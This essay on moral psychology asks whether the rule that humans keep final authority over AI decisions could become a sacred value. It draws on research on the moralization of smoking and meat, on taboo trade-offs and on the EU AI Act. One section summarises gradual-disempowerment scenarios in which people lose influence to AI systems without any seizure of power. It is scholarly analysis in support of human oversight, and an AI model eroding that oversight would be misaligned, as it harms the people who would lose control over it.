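# How practices become moral matters, and whether human authority over AI could become sacred

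## What it would mean for human authority over AI to be sacred

Moralization, as the psychologist Paul Rozin used the word, is the process by which something morally neutral becomes a matter of right and wrong, for one person or a whole culture. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on attitudes that people regard as moral, describes how attitudes to smoking, the stock example, moved from preference towards morality over fifty or sixty years. A few values go further and become sacred, which for the psychologist Philip Tetlock means that a community treats them as infinitely important and will not weigh them against ordinary goods, just as most people will not discuss a price for a child. Sacred things need not be religious. The sociologist Émile Durkheim called a thing sacred when a community set it apart and protected it with prohibitions,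 and people treat flags that way as well as altars.

AI systems now propose or make many decisions that people used to make alone, and one common response is the rule that a human should have the last word. People can follow that rule because it seems prudent or because the law requires it, and drop it when circumstances change. Whether the rule could become sacred, so that people would refuse to give it up for money, depends first on what it protects.

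### What counts as the last word

Human final authority is an arrangement in which a person can make, refuse or reverse a decision that an AI system proposes or carries out, and has the final say. A bank clerk who watches a program grant and refuse loans but cannot stop it has no such authority. If the bank required her to sign four hundred refusals a day, she would still have no real authority, because she would not have time to find the refusal she ought to reverse.

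The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring more from human overseers than a signature. Under *Article 14*, they must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other bodily features, nobody may normally act on the match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it.

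People can defer to AI a great deal and still keep final authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people give up judgement in real conversations with language models, separates deference from disempowerment. Adults sometimes hand a decision to someone else voluntarily, and the harm depends on whether they end up with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not their own. By the same reasoning, a doctor who accepts ninety-nine of a program's hundred recommendations keeps her authority as long as she could recognise the hundredth as a mistake and refuse it. But she could also lose that authority through disuse, without anyone taking it away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilization could fail, includes a future in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A community could, in principle, still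 hold the doctor's signature sacred after she had lost the ability to recognise and refuse a mistake.

### Four grades of attachment

Two people can obey the same rule but hold it in different ways. Skitka and colleagues distinguish preferences, conventions and moral convictions, and Tetlock's sacred values can serve as a fourth grade above these. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, though children just over three can already tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The grade depends on the person, not the rule. In the review's example of abortion, some people have a preference, others follow the doctrine of their religious community, and others hold a moral conviction. To find out which, researchers ask people how much their feelings on an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs.

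**Preference.** A preference is a matter of taste. People who hold one tolerate others whose tastes differ, hardly regard acting against it as a breach, and will set it aside for enough compensation. Someone who prefers a human voice on the telephone does not think worse of a neighbour who likes talking to the machine, and will probably talk to the machine too if the company takes enough off the bill.

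**Convention.** A convention carries a local notion of right and wrong that rests on authority or on what the group does. Driving on the left is wrong in the United States but acceptable in Britain. People who hold a convention object to a breach because it upsets coordination, not because they see anything bad in the act itself, so the act stops being wrong once the proper authority changes the rule. If offered compensation for a breach, they would naturally ask whether whoever is in charge of the rule has agreed to the exchange. *Article 14* itself reads like a convention, because people can weigh its requirements against other considerations. Its safeguards are to be "commensurate with the risks", and the requirement of two human checkers does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

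**Moral conviction.** People who hold a rule as a moral conviction believe it is objectively true and applies to everyone. Skitka and colleagues pooled results on 21 issues and report that the strength of people's moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing their position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universal. People with such a conviction don't think any authority can waive the rule. After the US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide, people's moral conviction on the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. People react to a breach with anger and a wish for distance, and they choose to sit farther from someone who disagrees with them on an issue they moralize.

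Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, found across three studies that people with moralized attitudes oppose political compromises, punish the politicians who make them and forgo material gains. Still, moral conviction comes in degrees, and it allows people to weigh one moral reason against another, so they may yield to a weightier duty.

**Sacred value.** Someone who holds a value sacred refuses even to compare it with other things. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) puts the reasoning as "to compare is to destroy". A man who can name the salary for which he would give up a friendship has already shown that he is not much of a friend. People therefore breach a sacred value earlier than they would a conviction, as soon as they seriously consider the exchange, so offering compensation is also a breach.

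Material incentives can also backfire. In experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, found that such incentives increased violent opposition to compromise over issues that participants held sacred. Violent opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. The University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes a similar result from Iran in 2010, where people who regarded the country's right to a nuclear programme as sacred opposed giving it up more violently when the deal included substantial economic aid or relief from sanctions. Resisting harder because money was offered is probably the most useful mark of a sacred value, since a person with only a moral conviction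 may simply turn the money down.

### An invented case: the transplant decision

In this invented case, a hospital uses an AI system to propose which patient should receive each donor organ, and a transplant doctor can refuse any proposal. Her refusals save some patients but lead to the deaths of more. Everyone agrees that the hospital would save two more patients in every hundred if the system decided alone. The hospital's board is considering letting it do so, and the company that makes the system has offered to pay for a new ward if the board agrees.

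Four members of the board hold the rule about the doctor's last word at four different grades.

The member with a preference would rather have a doctor decide, just as she would rather have a doctor with a kind manner. Two lives in a hundred are enough to settle the question for her, and the ward alone might have been enough.

The member who sees the rule as a convention wants to know who is entitled to change it. If the health ministry and the medical profession approve, he votes for the change with a clear conscience. Until they do, a colleague who quietly let the system decide alone would be breaching procedure, regardless of the new ward.

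The member with a moral conviction believes that leaving such a choice to a machine is wrong whatever the ministry says, and the ward does not tempt him. But the two patients trouble him, because he also believes it is wrong to let people die needlessly, and that second conviction may well prevail. Skitka and colleagues review several experiments in which people who were morally certain about an outcome stopped caring how it came about. Participants convinced of a defendant's guilt judged his death equally fair whether he was executed after a proper trial or killed by vigilantes. A board member whose strongest conviction is that patients must live has a reason to care less about who chooses among them. He might refuse to let the machine choose if it would save two more patients in a hundred, but agree if it would save ten.

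The member who holds the doctor's authority sacred believes the item should not be on the agenda. She thinks less of the colleague who asked for a week to consider it, and she takes the ward as an insult.

Her answer about the two patients is harder to predict, because most communities hold human life sacred as well. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes a taboo trade-off, which sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, from a tragic one, which sets two sacred values against each other. In the study, 228 people judged a fictional hospital director. When he had to choose between a child's liver transplant and a million dollars for other hospital needs, readers were angrier if he deliberated for a long time. Their outrage averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 when he decided quickly. When he had one liver and two dying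 boys, the pattern reversed, and outrage averaged 3.18 for the slow decision and 4.37 for the quick one. So the fourth board member can consistently refuse the ward immediately and agonize for a month over the patients. She could even give way in the end, as people do in tragic choices, without having traded the doctor's authority for an ordinary good.

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who react with outrage to a taboo trade-off often acquiesce once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. An administrator could make the invented offer sound tragic, or simply easy, by calling it "two lives against a doctor's prerogative", or make it sound like a bribe by calling it "taking the doctor out in return for a ward". Both descriptions fit the offer. The offer of a ward is therefore the clearer test of whether the rule is sacred, while the offer to save the patients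 tests how the rule fares against another sacred value.

None of the four objects to the AI system itself. Someone with a moral objection to AI in medicine would want the program out of the hospital even if it only gave advice and a doctor could overrule it. Someone attached to human authority can welcome the program's advice. The two attitudes are easy to confuse in a survey, because people with either one would say "no" when asked whether a machine should decide who gets a liver.

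### Why anyone asks

A major reason to ask this question is the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that humanity could gradually and permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the systems depend less on people, and votes and strikes lose much of their force. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight risks losing to a competitor that does not, and a politician may still appear to make the decisions while relying on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is.

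Kulveit and colleagues list cultural norms favouring human agency as a possible remedy, but expect such restraints to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a restraint sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, which is a serious problem for any rule that people are willing to trade. A sacred rule might work differently if the backfire effect carried over from territory and nuclear programmes to AI, since a better offer would then harden the refusal. But it would not protect those who refuse from competitors who accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces, where declining to adopt a superior system may look irresponsible, and suggests that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to gradual scenarios,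 including the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that human final authority could become sacred, and soon enough to matter, needs five premises.

1. **Neutral practices become moral by known routes.** The change in attitudes to smoking was no mystery or accident of one decade, and similar causes could act on attitudes to delegation.
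2. **Some moral values become sacred.** Communities sometimes go beyond condemning a breach and refuse to consider any exchange.
3. **An allocation of authority can be the object of such a value.** People would have to hold sacred the matter of who decides, as distinct from what that person decides. A vote and the right to a jury trial are allocations of this kind.
4. **Triggers and carriers exist.** A trigger is an event or experience that starts or speeds moralization, such as a scandal. A carrier is a group, institution or practice that spreads a moral view and hands it on, as a profession does when it trains its recruits.
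5. **The process can outrun habitual delegation.** The rule would have to gain its standing before people grow used to letting AI systems decide.

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the rule could become sacred too late, when the doctor at the hospital has not refused a proposal in years and no longer knows how she would judge one.

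## How a preference becomes a moral value: meat and smoking

The case for a sacred human authority starts from the premise that neutral practices become moral in known ways. Much of what psychologists know about this process goes back to Paul Rozin of the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Process of Moralization* (1999), he defined moralization as "the process through which preferences are converted into values". His main examples were eating meat and smoking. These are useful examples because some people give up meat or cigarettes for moral reasons and others for their health, so researchers can compare people who behave alike but have different reasons.

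### The process and its two routes

People seldom defend a preference. Someone who likes eggplant and dislikes olives has no reason to wonder whether the two attitudes are consistent, or to collect arguments against olives. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) argue that values last longer than preferences, and that people regard their values as part of who they are and look for reasons to support them.

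A person and the culture around her can be at different stages. A student who visits a slaughterhouse and gives up meat in horror has moralized it, even if her whole family still eats meat. A culture has moralized meat when enough people and institutions treat eating it as wrong that children learn the judgement without visiting a slaughterhouse. In 1997 Rozin and colleagues thought Americans were at an early stage with meat, since only a small minority had moralized it, and much further along with cigarettes.

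A person can begin to see eating meat or smoking as a moral issue for emotional or intellectual reasons. Rozin and colleagues concluded from their interviews that watching an animal being killed for meat, or losing a relative to lung cancer, can have a powerful effect. Reading a book about animal rights or studying the statistics on smoking can also be enough.

Rozin describes two routes by which a preference becomes a moral value. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) explains that in one of them, moral piggybacking, a person learns or experiences something that connects a practice to a moral principle she already holds. *Resisting Moralisation in Health Promotion* gives the example of a man choosing between brands of coffee. His choice seems to have no moral content until we suppose that one of the companies exploits its workers. If he already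 believes that exploitation is wrong, learning this is enough to make the choice a moral one for him.

In moral expansion, a person or a culture acquires a new moral principle. Mental Health at Home's *What Is Moralization* (2021), a popular summary, describes the result as brand new moral beliefs that come from learning or experience. Expansion is harder to illustrate, because almost any new principle resembles an old one. Someone who has always thought cruelty wrong, and then sees how pigs die, is piggybacking. Someone who comes to believe that animals have rights may have acquired a new principle or only extended an old belief in rights to more creatures.

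The difference matters for human final authority. Someone who objects to a program's loan refusals because they are unfair to some applicants is piggybacking on fairness, and she should drop the objection if the bank installs a fair program. Anyone who wants a human to make the final decision even when a program is both fair and accurate needs another principle, either an old one about who decides or a new one. Piggybacking is probably quicker, since it only requires connecting the practice to an existing principle, but the moral view can lose its support if the facts change.

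Feinberg and colleagues also observed piggybacking as it happened. They followed students through a university course that dealt with the suffering of farm animals, and in two further studies they showed participants a short series of evocative videos. They measured beliefs and emotions repeatedly. Participants came to moralize meat in two main ways, by connecting it with principles they already held and by feeling moral emotions such as guilt and disgust.

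The moral principles a campaigner can appeal to depend on the culture. Rozin and colleagues thought that American morality centres on whether people are denied rights or opportunities, so a campaigner there has to show that a practice threatens someone's rights or welfare. They expected people in Hindu India to moralize a wider range of things, because offences against purity carry more moral weight there.

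Once someone has moralized a practice, the process tends to continue. People who give up red meat for moral reasons often go on to refuse other animal foods, and their commitment grows. Rozin and colleagues attribute this to the wish to be consistent. A woman who refuses beef because cows suffer will eventually have to think about chickens too, which she wouldn't if she had given up beef because of her cholesterol. People who have taken a strong, irreversible position also tend to seek out information that supports it.

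### The vegetarian study

To test some of these claims, in 1987 Rozin and colleagues surveyed people who avoided meat. They advertised on the University of Pennsylvania campus for "meat avoiders, vegetarians, and people reluctant to eat meat", and put up a sign in a nearby natural-food shop. Each questionnaire came with a stamped envelope and a dollar. They received 119 replies and excluded 15 from Jews who kept kosher, the only respondents who avoided meat for religious reasons. They report analysing 103 people, although their groups add up to 104. The average age was about 27, and two thirds were women.

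Respondents rated their agreement with 20 possible reasons for avoiding meat and marked which had been among their first. Health was the most popular reason, with 43.7 per cent agreeing strongly that a vegetarian diet was healthier. The wastefulness of meat in a world where people starve came next, with 38.2 per cent, followed by the suffering and the killing of animals, with 35 per cent each.

Rozin and colleagues mainly compared 36 people whose first reasons were moral or ecological with 26 whose first reasons concerned health. They left out the other 42 because those people had started with both kinds of reason or with neither. They counted ecological reasons as moral because they considered harm to the earth a moral concern.

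| Measure | Moral origin (36 people) | Health origin (26 people) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with all 20 reasons (20 to 100) | 67.7 | 57.7 | Yes |
| Agreement with the 9 reasons that were neither moral, ecological nor about health (9 to 45) | 28.5 | 24.9 | Yes, but weakly |
| Range of animal foods refused (9 to 27) | 23.8 | 19.9 | Yes |
| Disgust at meat | 9.9 | 6.9 | Yes |
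| Liking for the taste, smell, texture and look of meat (4 to 36) | 13.4 | 15.5 | No |

The score for all 20 reasons was bound to favour the moral group, because the list contained seven moral and ecological reasons and only four about health. The second row of the table corrects for this by counting only reasons outside both categories, such as the price of meat or the appeal of being a vegetarian. People who began for moral reasons also agreed slightly more with these. This gives modest support to the idea that people who take a moral view of a practice adopt other reasons for their position over time.

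Disgust showed a clearer difference. The score combined how repulsive people found eating meat, whether the thought of it made them nauseous, and how much they would like a soup they normally enjoyed if a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, had fallen into it. Someone who avoids meat for health reasons has no reason to mind the drop. The more strongly respondents held moral and ecological reasons, the more they minded it, even after the researchers controlled for health reasons. They were also much more likely to believe that meat makes people aggressive or more like animals, with a correlation of 0.77.

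Rozin and colleagues also predicted, wrongly, that moral vegetarians would come to dislike the taste of meat. The two groups hardly differed in how they rated its taste, smell, texture and look, and the small differences were not all in the same direction. An earlier survey of vegetarians by Amato and Partridge (1989), which Rozin and colleagues discuss, had found that 48 per cent craved meat at times, and that moral vegetarians were as likely to do so as the others. A person can find the idea of eating meat repulsive and still enjoy its smell.

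That failure is relevant to delegation to AI. If moralizing meat left the pleasure of eating it largely intact, people who came to think it wrong to let a machine decide might still find it convenient. A moral rule would then have to hold despite that temptation.

Rozin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was neither random nor large. It came from one university neighbourhood and consisted of people who answered an advertisement about avoiding meat. People who had tried vegetarianism and given it up were unlikely to reply, so the study cannot show whether moral vegetarians stay vegetarian longer than others, although Rozin and colleagues expected that they would. Since respondents answered only once, we also cannot tell whether moral reasons produced the disgust, whether disgust led people to look for moral reasons, or whether something else, such as a tender-hearted temperament,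 produced both. The study also grouped respondents by their own recollection of why they had started. The theory predicts that moral vegetarians acquire better reasons over the years, which would make their original motive easy to misremember.

### Smoking: warnings, other people's lungs, bans and stigma

The history of smoking covers a whole society over decades, which no questionnaire can do. Campaigners attacked tobacco long before scientists understood its effects, and *Antismoking Movement From 1950* (2016), in Tobacco in History and Culture, traces their strategies to Christian morality. Campaigners after the Second World War could add scientific evidence. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published studies linking cigarettes with lung cancer, but the number of Americans who smoked kept growing.

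**Health warnings.** In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that the death rate from lung cancer was about 1,000 per cent higher among men who smoked cigarettes than among men who did not. More than 42 per cent of the population, about 70 million people, smoked that year. US cigarette packets carried a health warning from 1966, and cigarette advertisements disappeared from American radio and television in 1971.

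None of this made smoking immoral in Rozin's sense. A smoker who read the warning and smoked anyway was perhaps foolish, but he could answer that he was risking only his own health.

**Passive smoking.** That answer stopped working when researchers found that smoke harmed bystanders. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes disease in healthy non-smokers. Smoking is the standard example of moral piggybacking. According to Rozin and colleagues, the evidence of harm to bystanders let people bring smoking under a principle that nearly everyone already held, the ban on harming others.

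A US ban on smoking on short domestic flights took effect in 1988, and California extended its workplace smoking ban to bars in 1998. A history of the campaign in a 2000 Surgeon General's report, published by the CDC, the US public health agency, said that some of the most dynamic changes were still under way. In 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs.

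Disapproval then spread from the smoke to the smoker. In *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, Sæbø and Lund (2024) analysed surveys of 7,792 Norwegians from 2011 and 2013. Of the respondents, 59.1 per cent agreed that "most people think less of a person who smokes". The question was about what other people think, so the result does not show how many respondents themselves looked down on smokers.

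Some smoking laws came before the evidence that second-hand smoke could kill. Minnesota restricted smoking in most public places in 1975, six years before Hirayama's study. Non-smokers already disliked the smell and the stinging eyes, and some of them got laws passed. The later evidence may have given moral force to this existing complaint. Bans may also have strengthened the moral view, since having to smoke outside makes a person look as if he is doing something wrong.

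Rozin and Singh looked for signs of this change in individuals. In a survey published in 1999, they asked Americans about their feelings and beliefs about cigarettes. *Addiction and Moralization* quotes their hypothesis that people would like or dislike an activity more strongly once they had moralized it, and that moral meaning would lead them to internalize the attitude more than knowledge of health risks would. According to Feinberg and colleagues' summary of the results, disgust at smoking strongly predicted judging it immoral, more strongly than the belief that smoking causes harm did. Rozin and Singh also found some evidence that people who thought second-hand smoke was more harmful were more likely to judge smoking immoral.

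The result for disgust fits awkwardly with the standard example, in which harm to bystanders led people to moralize the behavior, and with *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, which suggests that people come to moralize many health issues by perceiving harm in them. Like the vegetarian study, the survey can show which attitudes go together but not which came first.

### What follows from moralization, and what favours it

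Rozin's theory matters to the question of human authority mainly because of the consequences that *The Process of Moralization* attributes to moralizing a practice. Parents pass moral attitudes on to their children more successfully than they pass on tastes. Governments and other institutions take an interest, and scientists do supporting research. People feel entitled to censure others, and they look for further reasons to support their view. If all of this held for the rule that humans have final authority over AI, people who had never thought much about AI would defend it, and it would reach people too young to remember a time before it.

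The evidence for these claims is uneven. The vegetarian study directly tested the claim that reasons accumulate and found modest support for it. The link with disgust was better tested. The claim about families rests on earlier research, which found that families pass on values more effectively than preferences. Rozin and colleagues predicted that moral vegetarians would resemble their parents more than health vegetarians resemble theirs, but said they knew of no data on this.

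The claim about institutions draws on the history of smoking, where it is hard to separate cause from effect. The US government put warnings on packets when smoking was still mostly a question of health, so institutional support did not depend on prior moral disapproval. The claim that moralization licenses people to censure others has somewhat better support. Danish and American smokers interviewed for *Risk Perception and Moralization Among Smokers in the USA and Denmark* (Helweg-Larsen, Tobias and Cerban, 2010) gave many accounts of facing moral disapproval. On Rozin's claim that values are durable, Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes people see as moral tend to survive a direct challenge.

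Rozin also suggested that a practice is more likely to be moralized if it harms children, if those who do it belong to a group that people already stigmatize, or if the culture is predominantly Protestant. Rozin and colleagues call this "an initial effort" to identify such factors, and the vegetarian study tested none of them.

A later study of vaping bears on two of the conditions. Arhiri, Gherman and Holman (2022), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moralization*, questioned 348 Romanians who had never vaped habitually, while parliament was considering a bill to restrict e-cigarettes and health officials were urging a ban to protect children. Participants who believed that vaping harms children moralized it more. Those who had a poor opinion of vapers, or who pictured the typical vaper as trashy, immature or arrogant, also moralized it more, even after the researchers controlled for disgust,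 anger and the belief in harm to children.

The effect of disliking vapers was small. Adding people's views of vapers to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from roughly 56 to 58 per cent. Participants were recruited through friends and acquaintances. They also answered only once, so they may have thought badly of vapers because they already thought vaping wrong. Sæbø and Lund similarly describe the stigma of smokers as a likely unintended result of tobacco policy. Stigma could be a condition of moralization, a consequence of it, or both in turn.

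Arhiri and colleagues also found an unusual kind of piggybacking. People who regarded smoking as a moral issue were more likely to moralize vaping, as were people who regarded self-control as morally important. People who have already moralized cigarettes apparently find it easy to extend that judgement to a similar device, even though e-cigarettes produce vapour and many experts think they are less harmful. New moral views can therefore draw on recent ones as well as ancient principles.

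The Protestant condition still has the weakest support. In Romania, the importance participants placed on religion did not predict whether they moralized vaping, but the country is mostly Orthodox, so this is weak evidence about Protestantism. Rozin's leading example, the United States, is Protestant, rich, individualistic and litigious, and any of these traits might explain why it turned against cigarettes early. Denmark is historically Lutheran but was much more lenient about smoking.

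Stigma may be the hardest condition for human final authority to meet. Smokers were already a minority when other people began to look down on them, and vapers have always been one. But the people who let AI systems decide things for them include doctors, bank managers and civil servants, and people find it harder to despise a habit that their own doctor shares.

### Whether moral disapproval changes what people do

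The evidence is mixed on whether moral disapproval makes smokers quit. If it does, a moral rule about delegation might also restrain people who already delegate a great deal. The smokers Helweg-Larsen and colleagues interviewed had responded to disapproval by changing when and where they smoked, but not how much. They accepted some of the moral criticism, though the Danes accepted less of it than the Americans. They also played down the risks to themselves and others.

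In *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?*, Helweg-Larsen (2014) followed this up by surveying representative samples of 429 smokers in Denmark and 431 in the United States twice, six months apart. Danish smokers moralized smoking less than American smokers did and thought themselves less likely to get lung cancer. But Danes who moralized smoking more at the start saw their own risk as higher six months later and had cut down on smoking. They were also somewhat more inclined to quit, though this result was only marginally significant. Moralizing seemed to strengthen their intention to quit by making them take their own risk more seriously.

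Among the Americans, moral disapproval marginally predicted a rise in perceived risk but did not predict a change in smoking or in the intention to quit. One possible explanation is that the country had already moralized smoking, so the smokers whom moral arguments could persuade had mostly quit, and those who remained were either unmoved by the arguments or too addicted to act on them. Helweg-Larsen's survey cannot confirm this, since it included only people who still smoked. Another possible explanation, offered by Feinberg and colleagues, is that people resist pressure that seems to threaten their freedom. They cite research in which warnings about smoking made smokers less inclined to quit.

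The comparison with delegation is imperfect, because nobody is addicted to an AI system the way smokers are addicted to nicotine. But the adjustment smokers described in interviews carries over fairly easily. If a hospital came to disapprove of deferring to a program, its doctors might defer just as often but be more careful about who saw them do it.

### Amoralization

The process can also run backwards, turning values into preferences. Rozin and colleagues call this amoralization, and they saw it happening in American attitudes to divorce and to smoking marijuana, though they mentioned each example only briefly and gave no data. For example, a man who once thought his divorced neighbour had done something wrong might come to think that the marriage simply didn't suit her, and that her divorce is none of his business.

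People can become more tolerant of a practice and still see it as a moral matter. Someone who used to condemn marijuana may now campaign to legalize it because he thinks it unjust to imprison people for using it. He has changed sides but kept his moral conviction, whereas amoralization would have left him indifferent. Both changes produce the same vote in a referendum, so a change in the law is poor evidence that people have stopped seeing the practice as a question of right and wrong. Psychologists still know much less about amoralization than about moralization. In *Moralization*, a review of the field, Zhang (2026) names the mechanisms of amoralization as a research priority.

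Amoralization may be the more pressing possibility for human final authority. Many people would now feel that something was wrong if a machine alone decided who got a liver transplant. If machines made such choices for long enough and nothing terrible happened, people might stop feeling this way without anyone persuading them to.

Attitudes to cigarettes changed in a similar way and then reversed. Around the start of the twentieth century, campaigners condemned smoking as a vice, and more than a dozen American states banned the sale of cigarettes. All had repealed their bans by 1927, and for the next few decades offering a guest a cigarette was ordinary good manners.

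## Harm, disgust and emotion as causes of moralization

Smoking became a moral matter in the decades when people learned that it hurt bystanders. But in Rozin and Singh's survey, disgust at smoking predicted moral disapproval better than belief in its harms did. Psychologists have tested whether such beliefs and feelings come before the disapproval or after it by trying to change what people believe or feel about a practice, and by questioning the same people repeatedly as their views changed.

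### The search for a victim

According to the theory of dyadic morality, developed by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, people judge an act by how closely it resembles a template in which a wrongdoer intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. Child abuse fits this template and double-parking hardly does, so people condemn child abuse far more strongly. On this account, a neutral practice becomes a moral matter when people begin to see a victim in it.

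People can moralize a practice even when its victim isn't real. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025), by Samuel Pratt and colleagues, gives the example of Adam Clarke, who claimed in the 1800s that masturbation had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox, and thought it immoral for that reason. People can also find victims in acts that seem to have none. When researchers asked about someone who defiled a dead animal, 40 per cent of participants said the act could harm the animal, 35 per cent the person doing it, and 5 per cent society.

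This makes the theory flexible and hard to refute. If critics point to an act that people condemn although it hurts nobody, the theory's defenders can reply that people perceive harm in it anyway. Some researchers argue that people condemn an act first and find the victim afterwards. A survey would show the same link between perceived harm and condemnation either way, so an experiment that adds or removes a victim is a better test.

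Pratt and colleagues used both methods. They first questioned 498 Americans to build a scale that separately measures the beliefs that poor health harms oneself, other people and society. Then they gave the scale to another 700. The belief that poor health harms other people accounted for a quarter of the variation in how strongly participants moralized health. The researchers had expected the other two beliefs to matter too, but neither did. General sensitivity to disgust did not matter either.

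They next asked 196 people about eight issues, including exercise, cigarettes, marijuana and flu shots. Belief in harm to others predicted moralization for seven of them, most strongly for exercise and least strongly for flu shots and staying home when ill. For the eighth, access to health insurance, the only predictor was belief in harm to oneself.

These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because agreeing with one statement on the scale, "Unhealthy people tend to act harmfully toward other people in general", already means partly condemning unhealthy people. The scale also covered poor health in general, so it does not show whether people who moralized marijuana thought marijuana itself hurt anyone.

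The two experiments avoid this problem. In one, 196 people read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded town festival while ill. Some read that the illness was extremely contagious, others that it posed no risk to anyone. Jordan either looked healthy or had boils and rashes, some of them oozing. Contagion explained about a third of the variation in how far readers saw Jordan's behaviour as a moral issue, while Jordan's appearance explained 0.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

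This is good evidence that harm matters. It is weaker evidence that disgust doesn't, because readers may have been disgusted by Jordan's boils but not by the walk past the food trucks. In a pilot study, however, people did rate the behaviour as more disgusting when Jordan had boils. As Pratt and colleagues acknowledge, many people already moralize going out in public while sick, so the experiment does not show a neutral practice becoming a moral one.

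For the second experiment they therefore chose sleep medication, which hardly anyone moralizes. 282 people read about Jordan starting or stopping a sleep aid and rated how much they saw sleep aids as a moral issue. They then read that choices like Jordan's either cause or prevent 2,000 traffic deaths a year, and gave a second rating. The average rating rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. The rise did not differ reliably between those who read about causing deaths and those who read about preventing them. Pratt and colleagues conclude that preventing harm can moralize a practice too.

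Part of the small rise may come from answering the same questions twice, since every participant read about traffic deaths and there was no comparison group whose second passage left them out. But the information clearly changed the direction of people's judgements. They thought Jordan's choice was morally worse if it caused deaths and better if it prevented them.

### What disgust might do

Disgust might cause moralization, so that a practice nobody minded comes to seem wrong because it disgusts people. It might only strengthen a moral judgement that people have already made. Or it might result from that judgement, as when someone decides that killing pigs is wrong and later feels queasy at the thought of bacon. The disgust that Rozin found among moral vegetarians is consistent with all three possibilities.

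Several early experiments seemed to show that disgust was a cause of moralization. Feinberg and colleagues cite studies in which participants made to feel disgusted judged unusual sexual behaviour and untidiness more harshly. The disgust in such experiments is often incidental, meaning that it comes from something unrelated to the act being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. Landy and Goodwin pooled the experiments on incidental disgust in 2015, and according to Skitka and colleagues the connection with moral judgement has proven tenuous. Schnall and colleagues, who had run some of the early studies, replied that the pooled results confirmed most of their own findings and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusion.

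Even a reliable effect of bad smells would explain little about moralization, because new practices rarely come with an unrelated bad smell. Integral disgust, which the practice itself provokes, matters more. Defenders of the harm account argue that disgust leads to condemnation only when people also perceive harm. Changing a nappy, for example, is disgusting, but nobody thinks it wrong. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, report three studies in which people who found an act more disgusting also condemned it more, but largely because they thought it more harmful. In many cases the link between disgust and condemnation disappeared completely once the researchers took perceived harm into account. This held even for offences against purity that seem to hurt nobody.

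Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) distinguished the gut feeling of disgust from the opinion that something is disgusting. In a double-blind experiment, they gave healthy young adults either a drug or a placebo before asking them to judge everyday wrongs such as lying and stranger ones such as sex with a corpse. Pratt and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that visceral disgust does not itself drive moral condemnation. If that is right, a person can sincerely call an act disgusting and condemn it without any gut feeling contributing to the judgment.

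### Abortion pictures and an election

*Attitude Moralization: Probably Not Intuitive or Rooted in Perceptions of Harm*, by Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, is the most direct challenge to the harm account. It reviews two experiments and a field study. In the experiments, which Skitka and colleagues describe in more detail, Wisneski and Skitka showed participants pictures of aborted fetuses, disgusting pictures unrelated to abortion, such as overflowing toilets, or neutral pictures, such as office furniture. Participants then reported how strong their moral conviction about abortion was.

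Some participants saw the pictures for long enough to recognize them, while others saw them too briefly to do so. The brief exposures tested an influential idea of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, that moral judgements begin as quick emotional intuitions that need no conscious reasoning. If moralization worked like that, a picture might strengthen someone's conviction without her knowing why. A pilot test had confirmed that the pictures provoked disgust even when shown briefly.

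Only the abortion pictures strengthened moral conviction, and only in people who had consciously seen them. The pictures of toilets had no effect, which is consistent with the weak results for incidental disgust. Researchers found the same effect of abortion pictures in a further experiment, where they also measured participants' feelings and thoughts. Disgust accounted for the stronger conviction, but anger and beliefs about harm did not.

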